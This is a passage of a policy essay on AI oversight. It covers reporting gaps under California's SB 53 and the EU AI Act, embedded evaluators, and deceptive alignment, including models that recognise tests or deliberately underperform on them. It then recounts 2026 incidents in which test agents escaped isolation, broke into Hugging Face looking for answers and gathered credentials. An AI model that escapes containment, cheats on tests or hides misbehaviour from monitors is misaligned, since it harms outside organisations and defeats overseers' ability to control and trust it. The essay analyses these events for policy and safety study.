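Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI safe mainly by controlling what people allow it to do. Regulators can help only if an institution accountable for the outcome sees each important choice in time to influence it. Utah's officials saw Nolla's plans because the company needed their permission to prescribe, but an AI company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to use a new model internally.

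AI companies often deploy a model internally long before they release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise in that period. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of a model that tries to poison its successor. The danger also depends on company practices, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. An outsider who tests only the finished model can check very little of this. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to offer the embedded evaluation it recommends, but it could point to a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that arose too early in development for a final test to catch.

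### Who learns of each decision, and when

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Extensive internal use therefore requires a review, but the company conducts it itself and need not tell anyone outside beforehand.

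In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a company must write a Model Report on each model that justifies the risks it is accepting, describes how it uses the model to develop other models, and outlines its plans for the next six months.

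| Decision | What California's officials learn | What EU officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start training a very large model | Nothing about the particular model | That the model will pass a computing threshold, within two weeks of the company knowing it |
| Use the model throughout the company | A confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months | A description in the Model Report, due when the model goes on the market |
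| Use it to develop its successor | The same summary, if the company's risk assessment covers this use | The same report |
| Connect it to new tools or networks | No separate notice | An updated report, if the model is on the market and the change undermines the case for its safety |
| Release it | A public report by the day of release | The Model Report by the same day, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version |

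California's quarterly summaries are the only routine notice in the table that is specifically about internal use. But if a company starts using a model the day after it sends a summary, officials may not read about it for nearly three months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in that time. The law does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, halt the use they describe, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

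The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had made them confidential and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. According to a second committee analysis, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

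China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and the services must pass a security assessment before launch. But Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rule for public-facing services, so it leaves out a model that only the developer's staff use. The rule also mostly targets harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

### A theft with no known victim

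Companies must also report some incidents as they happen, but the definitions leave out some of the most dangerous ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Suppose a company discovers that an intruder copied the weights of its best model two weeks ago. It does not know who did it, and nobody has reported an attack or an injury.

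SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is the theft of weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Two of the others also require harm to have occurred. The fourth is deception by the model itself, which played no part in this theft. The company therefore does not have to report it. The law's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents.

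The theft probably does not count as a serious incident under the AI Act either. The Act's definition requires an AI system's failure to lead to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lawyer might argue that the theft harmed the company's own property, but the intruder caused that harm, and the AI system did not malfunction.

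The Code of Practice, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly includes the copying of weights by an intruder or by the model itself. However, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so a company would have a legal argument for not reporting such a breach.

| What happens | Must the company report it in California? | Must it report it in the EU? |
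|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights, with no known victim | No | Probably not under the Act, though the code sets a five-day deadline |
| The thief uses the model in an attack that kills someone | Yes, within 15 days of discovering it | Yes, within 10 days under the code |
| The thief uses it to steal $900 million and injures nobody | No | Probably, as serious harm to property |
| The model deceives its developer and copies out its own weights, with no known victim | Yes, if this happens outside a test for deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The same doubt as for an intruder |

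California does not require a report of the $900 million theft because property damage counts only above $1 billion.

Under *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, developers should protect their models against theft, but the duty to report begins only when a model causes a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that this is inconsistent, because lawmakers built the Act around risk, which includes harm that may never happen, but defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised.

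Waiting for harm before acting works fairly well when the same organisation sees both the failure and the injury, as an airline does after a crash. When someone steals a model's weights, the developer knows about the theft but may never hear of the victims, while the police or a hospital may see the victims without knowing about the theft. By the time someone connects the two, it is too late to warn likely targets, and the thief may have passed on copies that nobody can recall.

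### Reporting before harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before anyone is hurt:

1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely.
3. No single organisation can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

The theft of model weights nearly always meets the conditions about time and visibility, but whether severe harm is likely depends on the model. The theft is an emergency if the model can break into well-defended networks, and hardly matters if the model is no better than those anyone can download.

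Judging that likelihood during a crisis would be slow, and the company has incentives to be optimistic. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a short list of events that must always be reported, modelled on the World Health Organization's rules for epidemics, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Their list for AI has three events: stolen weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over a model. A fixed list will produce some false alarms. These do little harm if the only duty is to make a confidential report, but more if each report triggers a public emergency.

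California came close to adopting such a rule. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. By September, legislators had added the condition that the copying result in death or injury.

Gomez and colleagues applied their scheme to ten documented incidents. They marked five for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. This is a modest test because the scheme's designers also ran it, but it did expose a different weakness in existing laws. Regulators usually assess each incident separately, and some harms consist of many events that each look minor. For example, X's chatbot Grok produced non-consensual sexualised images of people at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. SB 53 measures catastrophe by the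 damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding such events together. EU rules do require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Requiring companies to report every such case would overwhelm officials. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies agree on categories, measure the usual rate and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. This could also help with the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes, if someone measures the right things before those risks get worse.

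### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also learn about internal decisions if a company gives them access. For a month in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw record of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

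Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

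OpenAI followed a month later with four evaluators, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may disclose the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it was not allowed to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

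Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

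Even limited access can reveal things that a public document leaves out. To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used a version with five passages that the public never saw, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought Anthropic would have informed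 the public better by describing the speed-up as about two.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so Anthropic's statement would probably have been lawful. An official who had only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. METR could have known, but Anthropic's redactions kept readers from fully checking METR's later assessment.

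These arrangements resemble the NRC's practice of keeping inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, but the law does not require them, and an AI company can decline to renew them. The evaluators make it much more likely that someone outside the company will see a dangerous decision in time, but they cannot stop a training run or delay a model's internal use. An institution with the authority to act still has to learn of the decision, and under the present rules that may happen only after the evaluators publish their findings.

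### What a passed test is worth

Evaluators rely heavily on tests, and so does the argument that many concrete decisions will come first. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a system must behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But behaving well in a minor task is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have behaved worse.

Deceptive alignment is the main reason to doubt that ordinary regulation would catch AI risks that come without precursor incidents. A deceptively aligned system appears to share its developers' aims during testing and early use, but acts harmfully once it has gained enough power. This could happen if training leaves a model with a goal slightly different from the intended one, and the model becomes able to work out that its developers are testing it and will retrain it if it misbehaves. It can then best pursue its own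 goal by behaving well until they can no longer correct it, and until then it gets the same test results as a safe model.

A milder version requires no long-term plan. If developers reward a model for its behaviour in tests, it may learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight, and that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly put what the grader seems to reward ahead of what the user asked for.

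A model can also underperform when it detects a test, which the Code of Practice includes in its definition of deception. The model's measured ability could then stay below a capability threshold, the level at which the company has promised extra precautions.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on whether the tests share a feature that reveals them as tests. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 20 percent of the tests that it mistakes for real work, and never in those it recognises. The table shows the chance that it passes 50 tests in a row.

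| Chance that the model recognises a test | Passes all 50 if it recognises each test independently | Passes all 50 if one giveaway exposes every test or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0.001% | about 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

If *r* is the chance of recognition, the middle column is (1 − 0.2(1 − *r*))⁵⁰ and the last column is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.8⁵⁰. Running more tests would eventually catch the model in the middle column, but in the last column the chance of passing never falls below *r*, however many tests the evaluators run.

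Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If a safe model always passes and a dangerous one has a 90 percent chance of recognizing a test, 50 passes would lower the regulator's estimate to about 4 percent if the model's recognition of each test was independent, but only to about 9 percent if the tests shared a giveaway. Evaluators should therefore vary their tests as much as possible and also look at how models behave in real work. Apollo's pilot will check whether models try to subvert controls during internal deployment, where a model that assumes it is being tested would be wrong.

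SB 53 makes little use of what tests reveal, because its reporting duty excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it. The exclusion is reasonable, because companies might test less if they had to report every alarming result to the state within 15 days. But officials may therefore learn of the most direct evidence of deception only from a later summary, with as much detail as the company chooses to give.

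### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deceptive alignment in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should work on before release and throughout a system's use. They note that testing for it is already a standard part of safety evaluation, and they expect advances in AI to make deception both easier to carry out and easier to detect.

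Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders have large advantages. A developer can look inside a model and run it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. A deceptive model that gets past these checks still faces other barriers, such as secure computer networks, financial controls and people who must approve important decisions. They add that training a system to maximise a single measure over a long period, a notoriously risky method, tends to produce agents that are more useless than dangerous. For example, a boat-racing program learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

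These are good reasons to think that deception will often fail, since a deceptive model has to evade every check. But the checks may share a weakness, as a set of tests can, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of looking inside a model depends on its design and on how much people invest in interpreting it. Engineers also usually improve a product by studying its failures, which is harder when a model conceals them.

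In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two camps both want controls that work even if a model's aims are wrong, but they disagree about how far such controls can be relied on. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that they will help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI increasingly surpasses human abilities, so it considers getting the aims right extremely important for strong AGI. Passing today's checks is therefore much better evidence about today's models than about the more capable ones that follow.

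The defenders' advantages also belong mainly to the developer. A regulator can inspect a model's internals or rerun its decisions only if the company grants access. Many of the outer barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor count on, such as a bank's controls or a hospital's caution, protect the bank or the hospital. When a company uses a model to write its own security software or train its next model, it is both the supplier and the customer. It may well start with small tasks and extend its trust gradually, but it decides for itself when the model has behaved well enough to be trusted with more.

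## What institutions did with the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026

Regulators who cannot see what AI companies decide internally may not learn of a danger until something goes wrong. That happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither case became a catastrophe, so governments and companies had a chance to act before anything worse happened, though institutions had a mixed record of acting on such warnings.

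### What turns a warning into action

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents promptly and one on helping each other after them. The Three Mile Island accident seven years earlier had produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

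Several things made it easier for governments to act after Chernobyl. Fallout crossed borders, so other governments had their own citizens to protect, and its source was soon beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had both Cold War blocs as members and had staff who could draft a treaty. The remedy was also simple, because countries had no duty to warn their neighbours and a treaty could create one. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad, but it made later action easier. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body in December 1979, and operators worldwide copied the idea after Chernobyl.

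These lessons come from a few famous cases, so they are a rough checklist. For AI, the hardest item may be agreement on the cause. Soares and Yudkowsky (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, expect people to blame the wrong thing. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the danger lies in bad users, or that a smarter model would have detected the trick, and use either argument as a reason to build more capable AI.

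Soares and Yudkowsky also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though a laboratory accident may have started the pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a shock mostly helps people carry out plans they had already made. Two examples cannot show how often that happens, though Chernobyl also fits, since the agency and its experts were already in place.

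### Why a warning may not slow a race

A warning can be perfectly clear and still leave everyone's incentives as they were. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, both rivals suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

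Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Each rival deploys once going first is better than coming second. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and the condition is *V* > *I*/*π*. Without a competitor, a developer would wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself, which requires *V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The rivals deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although each expects to lose by deploying until the prize reaches 262.5. If a warning convinces both that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the break-even prize rises to 512.5, but the rivals still deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads someone to change the payoffs.

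A warning might instead make both rivals less confident that the system is safe. In this example, cutting that confidence from 80 to 50 percent raises the trigger for deployment only from 12.5 to 20. If each rival believes its own system is safer than the other's, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. With *D* at 1,000, a difference of one percentage point is enough to lower the trigger to zero.

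The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting sometimes persuaded the rival to wait too, or gave researchers time to make the system safer, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a more hopeful result. In that model, two players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of coming first.

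If the loser were guaranteed about 49 percent of the prize, the rivals in Tan's example would also delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both sides together. Harm that falls only on whoever deploys does not cancel out between the rivals, so an accident that damages a company's own business might restrain it more than a danger to the whole world.

Some people who worry about AI expect leaders to act without waiting for a disaster, just as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. Politicians could usually wait for an industrial accident before acting because their own lives were not at stake. Losing control of AI would threaten them too, so they might treat it like a possible war once they understood this.

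That precedent supports only half of the argument, because leaders who fear for their lives may act quickly but may choose to race. The governments that grasped the danger earliest tried to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but never agreed on terms.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

The warnings of 2025 came mostly from laboratories, where models in staged tests had cheated, deceived their developers and tried blackmail to avoid modification. That August, Soares and Yudkowsky called the world's reaction "a collective shrug", partly because the behaviour was rare and the tests were contrived. That was a little harsh, as California adopted SB 53 soon afterwards. In November Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It argued for continuing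 to develop such models, because defenders needed the same abilities.

Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's hacking skill in April 2026, when it restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave a warning about the model's behaviour that month, disclosing that an internal copy of Mythos had gained unauthorised access and that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers.

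European officials could do little more than ask questions. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies would not have to answer the office's requests for information, or give it access to models where necessary, until August. Anthropic had voluntarily offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

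The American government acted much faster. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month created a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

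The June order is the best evidence from these two years that a government can restrict a leading AI model before a disaster happens. Three days is far too short for OSHA's consultation and weighing of costs. But acting this quickly made the process less transparent. By early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether its tests would catch a dangerous model, and companies can't easily predict the next intervention.

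Controls on released models also miss what companies do with unreleased ones. During the 19 days when Anthropic's models were off the market, agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release were extending their access to the company's internal systems.

### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

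| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet, against the rules of their training | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | Those in charge do not know what the earlier activity meant |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents are soon back on the internet | Apparently nobody |
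| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

OpenAI's staff were therefore the first people to see a warning, almost eight weeks before the company connected its models to the attack. The company had the evidence, but the people who handled the July incident did not know why it mattered. The information failed to reach people within the same company, whereas in 1974 United's warning about the approach to Dulles failed to reach another airline, TWA.

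The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous AI system had driven it "end to end". The company had already gone to the police, without knowing whose system it was. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose its role, because California's and New York's reporting rules apply only to much more serious incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, it disclosed that it had shut down another internal deployment, which had also got out of its isolated environment.

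OpenAI investigated thoroughly once it knew, bringing in outside security experts and publishing a technical report. METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Soares and Yudkowsky had complained that AI companies just retrain a model until its bad behaviour is rare, whereas NASA traced the causes of the Apollo 1 fire. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Attempts to cheat had also become more common during an earlier training run, which had then reinforced them.

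That is closer to an air-crash investigation than Soares and Yudkowsky expected. But while NASA's engineers understood every component of their spacecraft, OpenAI relied largely on what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down, so it can say only that the earlier training "may have contributed".

OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because engineers had improved the software knowing what to look for.

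Experts immediately disagreed about what the incident meant. OpenAI (2026) called it "unprecedented" in its first statement and a "warning shot" in August. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked how anyone would contain much more powerful models if these had escaped. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue, saying it "was asked to do something, and it did it". Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear safety systems, blamed weak isolation, in contrast to nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

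These readings call for different remedies. If the main fault was in how the models were isolated, companies need better security engineering, which other industries already know how to do. If it was in what the models learned in training, stronger barriers would only delay further failures. OpenAI's findings support both readings, and the company says it is working on both problems. But a government that accepted only Woodward's reading could reasonably conclude that it had seen an ordinary computer security failure, the kind of misattribution Soares and Yudkowsky predicted.

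### The European response

On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the EU's AI Office gained the power to respond by enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules seem designed for this kind of incident, since the risks they cover include loss of control and cyber offence (Fortune, 2026).

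By 26 August, after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). These requests come before any formal investigation (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

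OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Officials wanted to know how the two companies contain and test their models. Anthropic's case resembled OpenAI's, since its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

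On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

No formal investigation had begun 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That is a short time by the standards of ordinary regulation, where OSHA's fastest significant standard took 15 months, but a long time compared with the pace of model development. OpenAI published its findings in August, before its Astra model came out, and by early December British government testers had reported on both Astra and its successor.

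The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers say the Act doesn't cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law covers escaped models at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest power over AI companies applies only after the research stage, which is when these models escaped.

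While the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, the EU delayed another part of the Act. Companies that supply AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring will have to meet special duties for "high-risk" systems, and the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) records Parliament's June vote on an amendment to simplify the rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

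Parliament voted before the break-ins became public, so the delay was not a response to them, and the duties would not have governed OpenAI's tests. The delay matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on institutions controlling how people use AI. Europe put off many of its rules on use while it began enforcing its rules on the most capable models.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research systems, and moved staff onto security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs went ahead so that researchers could check the models' behaviour.

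It also wrote rules for monitoring models and pausing their activity. Software now has to monitor the written reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules address the failure in May, when nobody who saw the agents' behaviour recognised it as a reason to stop.

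Less than four weeks later, another research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

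The second escape shows that the August measures did not work well enough. The company responded more forcefully to this smaller event than it had to the first signs in May, when work continued after agents reached the internet.

Tan's model can account for a company pausing in the middle of a race when much of the danger is to the company itself, because such harm does not cancel out in the model. OpenAI was in that position, since the agents had also taken full control of a research cluster inside the company. OpenAI said that its response caused significant costs and delays to its research, and no law required it. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI could expect to remain a major competitor afterwards, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it believed that a pause of several months would let a rival win everything.

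### The attacks of the autumn

Criminals had fewer reasons to hold back. In August OpenAI warned that other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

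Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold. Investigators suspect that AI was used in many of the cases, but the count does not separate them from the rest.

Ordinary institutions did fairly well at noticing this danger. Victims knew that someone had attacked them, and the Japanese regulator already had a system for collecting their reports, so the rise in attacks showed up within weeks. The British agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but of a familiar kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agency could therefore give specific, useful advice even though it could not control the models.

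Thousands of organisations each decide whether to follow that advice. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI was still warning of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure that had been under way since at least October. Anthropic's restricted release in April may have given defenders a head start, but within five months attackers had capable enough tools from other sources.

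### Who acted, and how

| Warning | Who saw it first | Response | Kind of response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Anthropic | Access only for selected organisations | Company choice | Before any general release |
| Anthropic's most advanced models, June | Not public | Forced withdrawal | Emergency power | 3 days after the launch of Fable 5 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | An OpenAI team, in part | Training pause and new monitoring | Company choice | 4 weeks after disclosure |
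| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | The companies and their victims | EU requests for information | Ordinary deliberation | 5 weeks to the first requests, no formal investigation after 20 |
| Second escape at OpenAI | OpenAI | 11-day halt to its most advanced training and testing | Company choice | Not public |
| AI-assisted attacks, autumn | Victims | Official warnings and advice | Ordinary work of existing agencies | Up to 3 months to the British warning |

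The fastest responses came from companies and an emergency export-control order. Both have weaknesses that ordinary deliberation is meant to correct. A company can resume training when it likes, and it judges for itself whether its new safeguards are good enough. The order bound a company that might have disagreed, but it ended after 19 days and set no general standard. The EU's process could produce a reasoned decision that applies to every developer, if the Commission finishes it and the courts accept that the Commission has jurisdiction.

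The company responses also depended partly on luck. The agents at OpenAI caused an outage, and Hugging Face detected their intrusion and announced it. If the agents had been harder to notice, or the victim had had worse security, everyone could have had much less information to act on.

### Which dangers these incidents foreshadow

The autumn attacks are precursors of larger ones. An attack on a power grid would have the same causes as an attack on a small company: attackers with capable AI agents, and unpatched software. Regulators can count such attacks and learn from them, much as aviation regulators learn from near misses.

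The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of a precursor to a serious accident involving AI agents. As Booth notes, similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. Such an accident would have the same causes: an agent that will not give up, training that rewarded cheating, and no monitoring. This supports the argument that weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to appear in small trials, before anyone grants a system important powers. In this case, the agents gained access to Hugging Face that nobody had granted them, and the trial itself caused the harm.

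The incident only partly resembles a precursor to losing control of AI altogether. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Theorists have long feared that AI systems would seek such resources whatever their goals. But other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents were only trying to score well on a test, and there is no sign that they were waiting for a chance to act against their developers.

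The incidents also did not show what would happen if a model secretly shaped the training of its successor, helped someone build a biological weapon, or gradually wore down a society's ability to cope with shocks. The case of a deceptively aligned system remains untested too. The agents at OpenAI wrote openly about what they were doing, and sometimes about their doubts over whether it was allowed, and their activity was heavy enough to crash a server. OpenAI's new monitoring relies on that openness, which a system trying to conceal its aims would avoid.

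## Deciding about a risk with no track record

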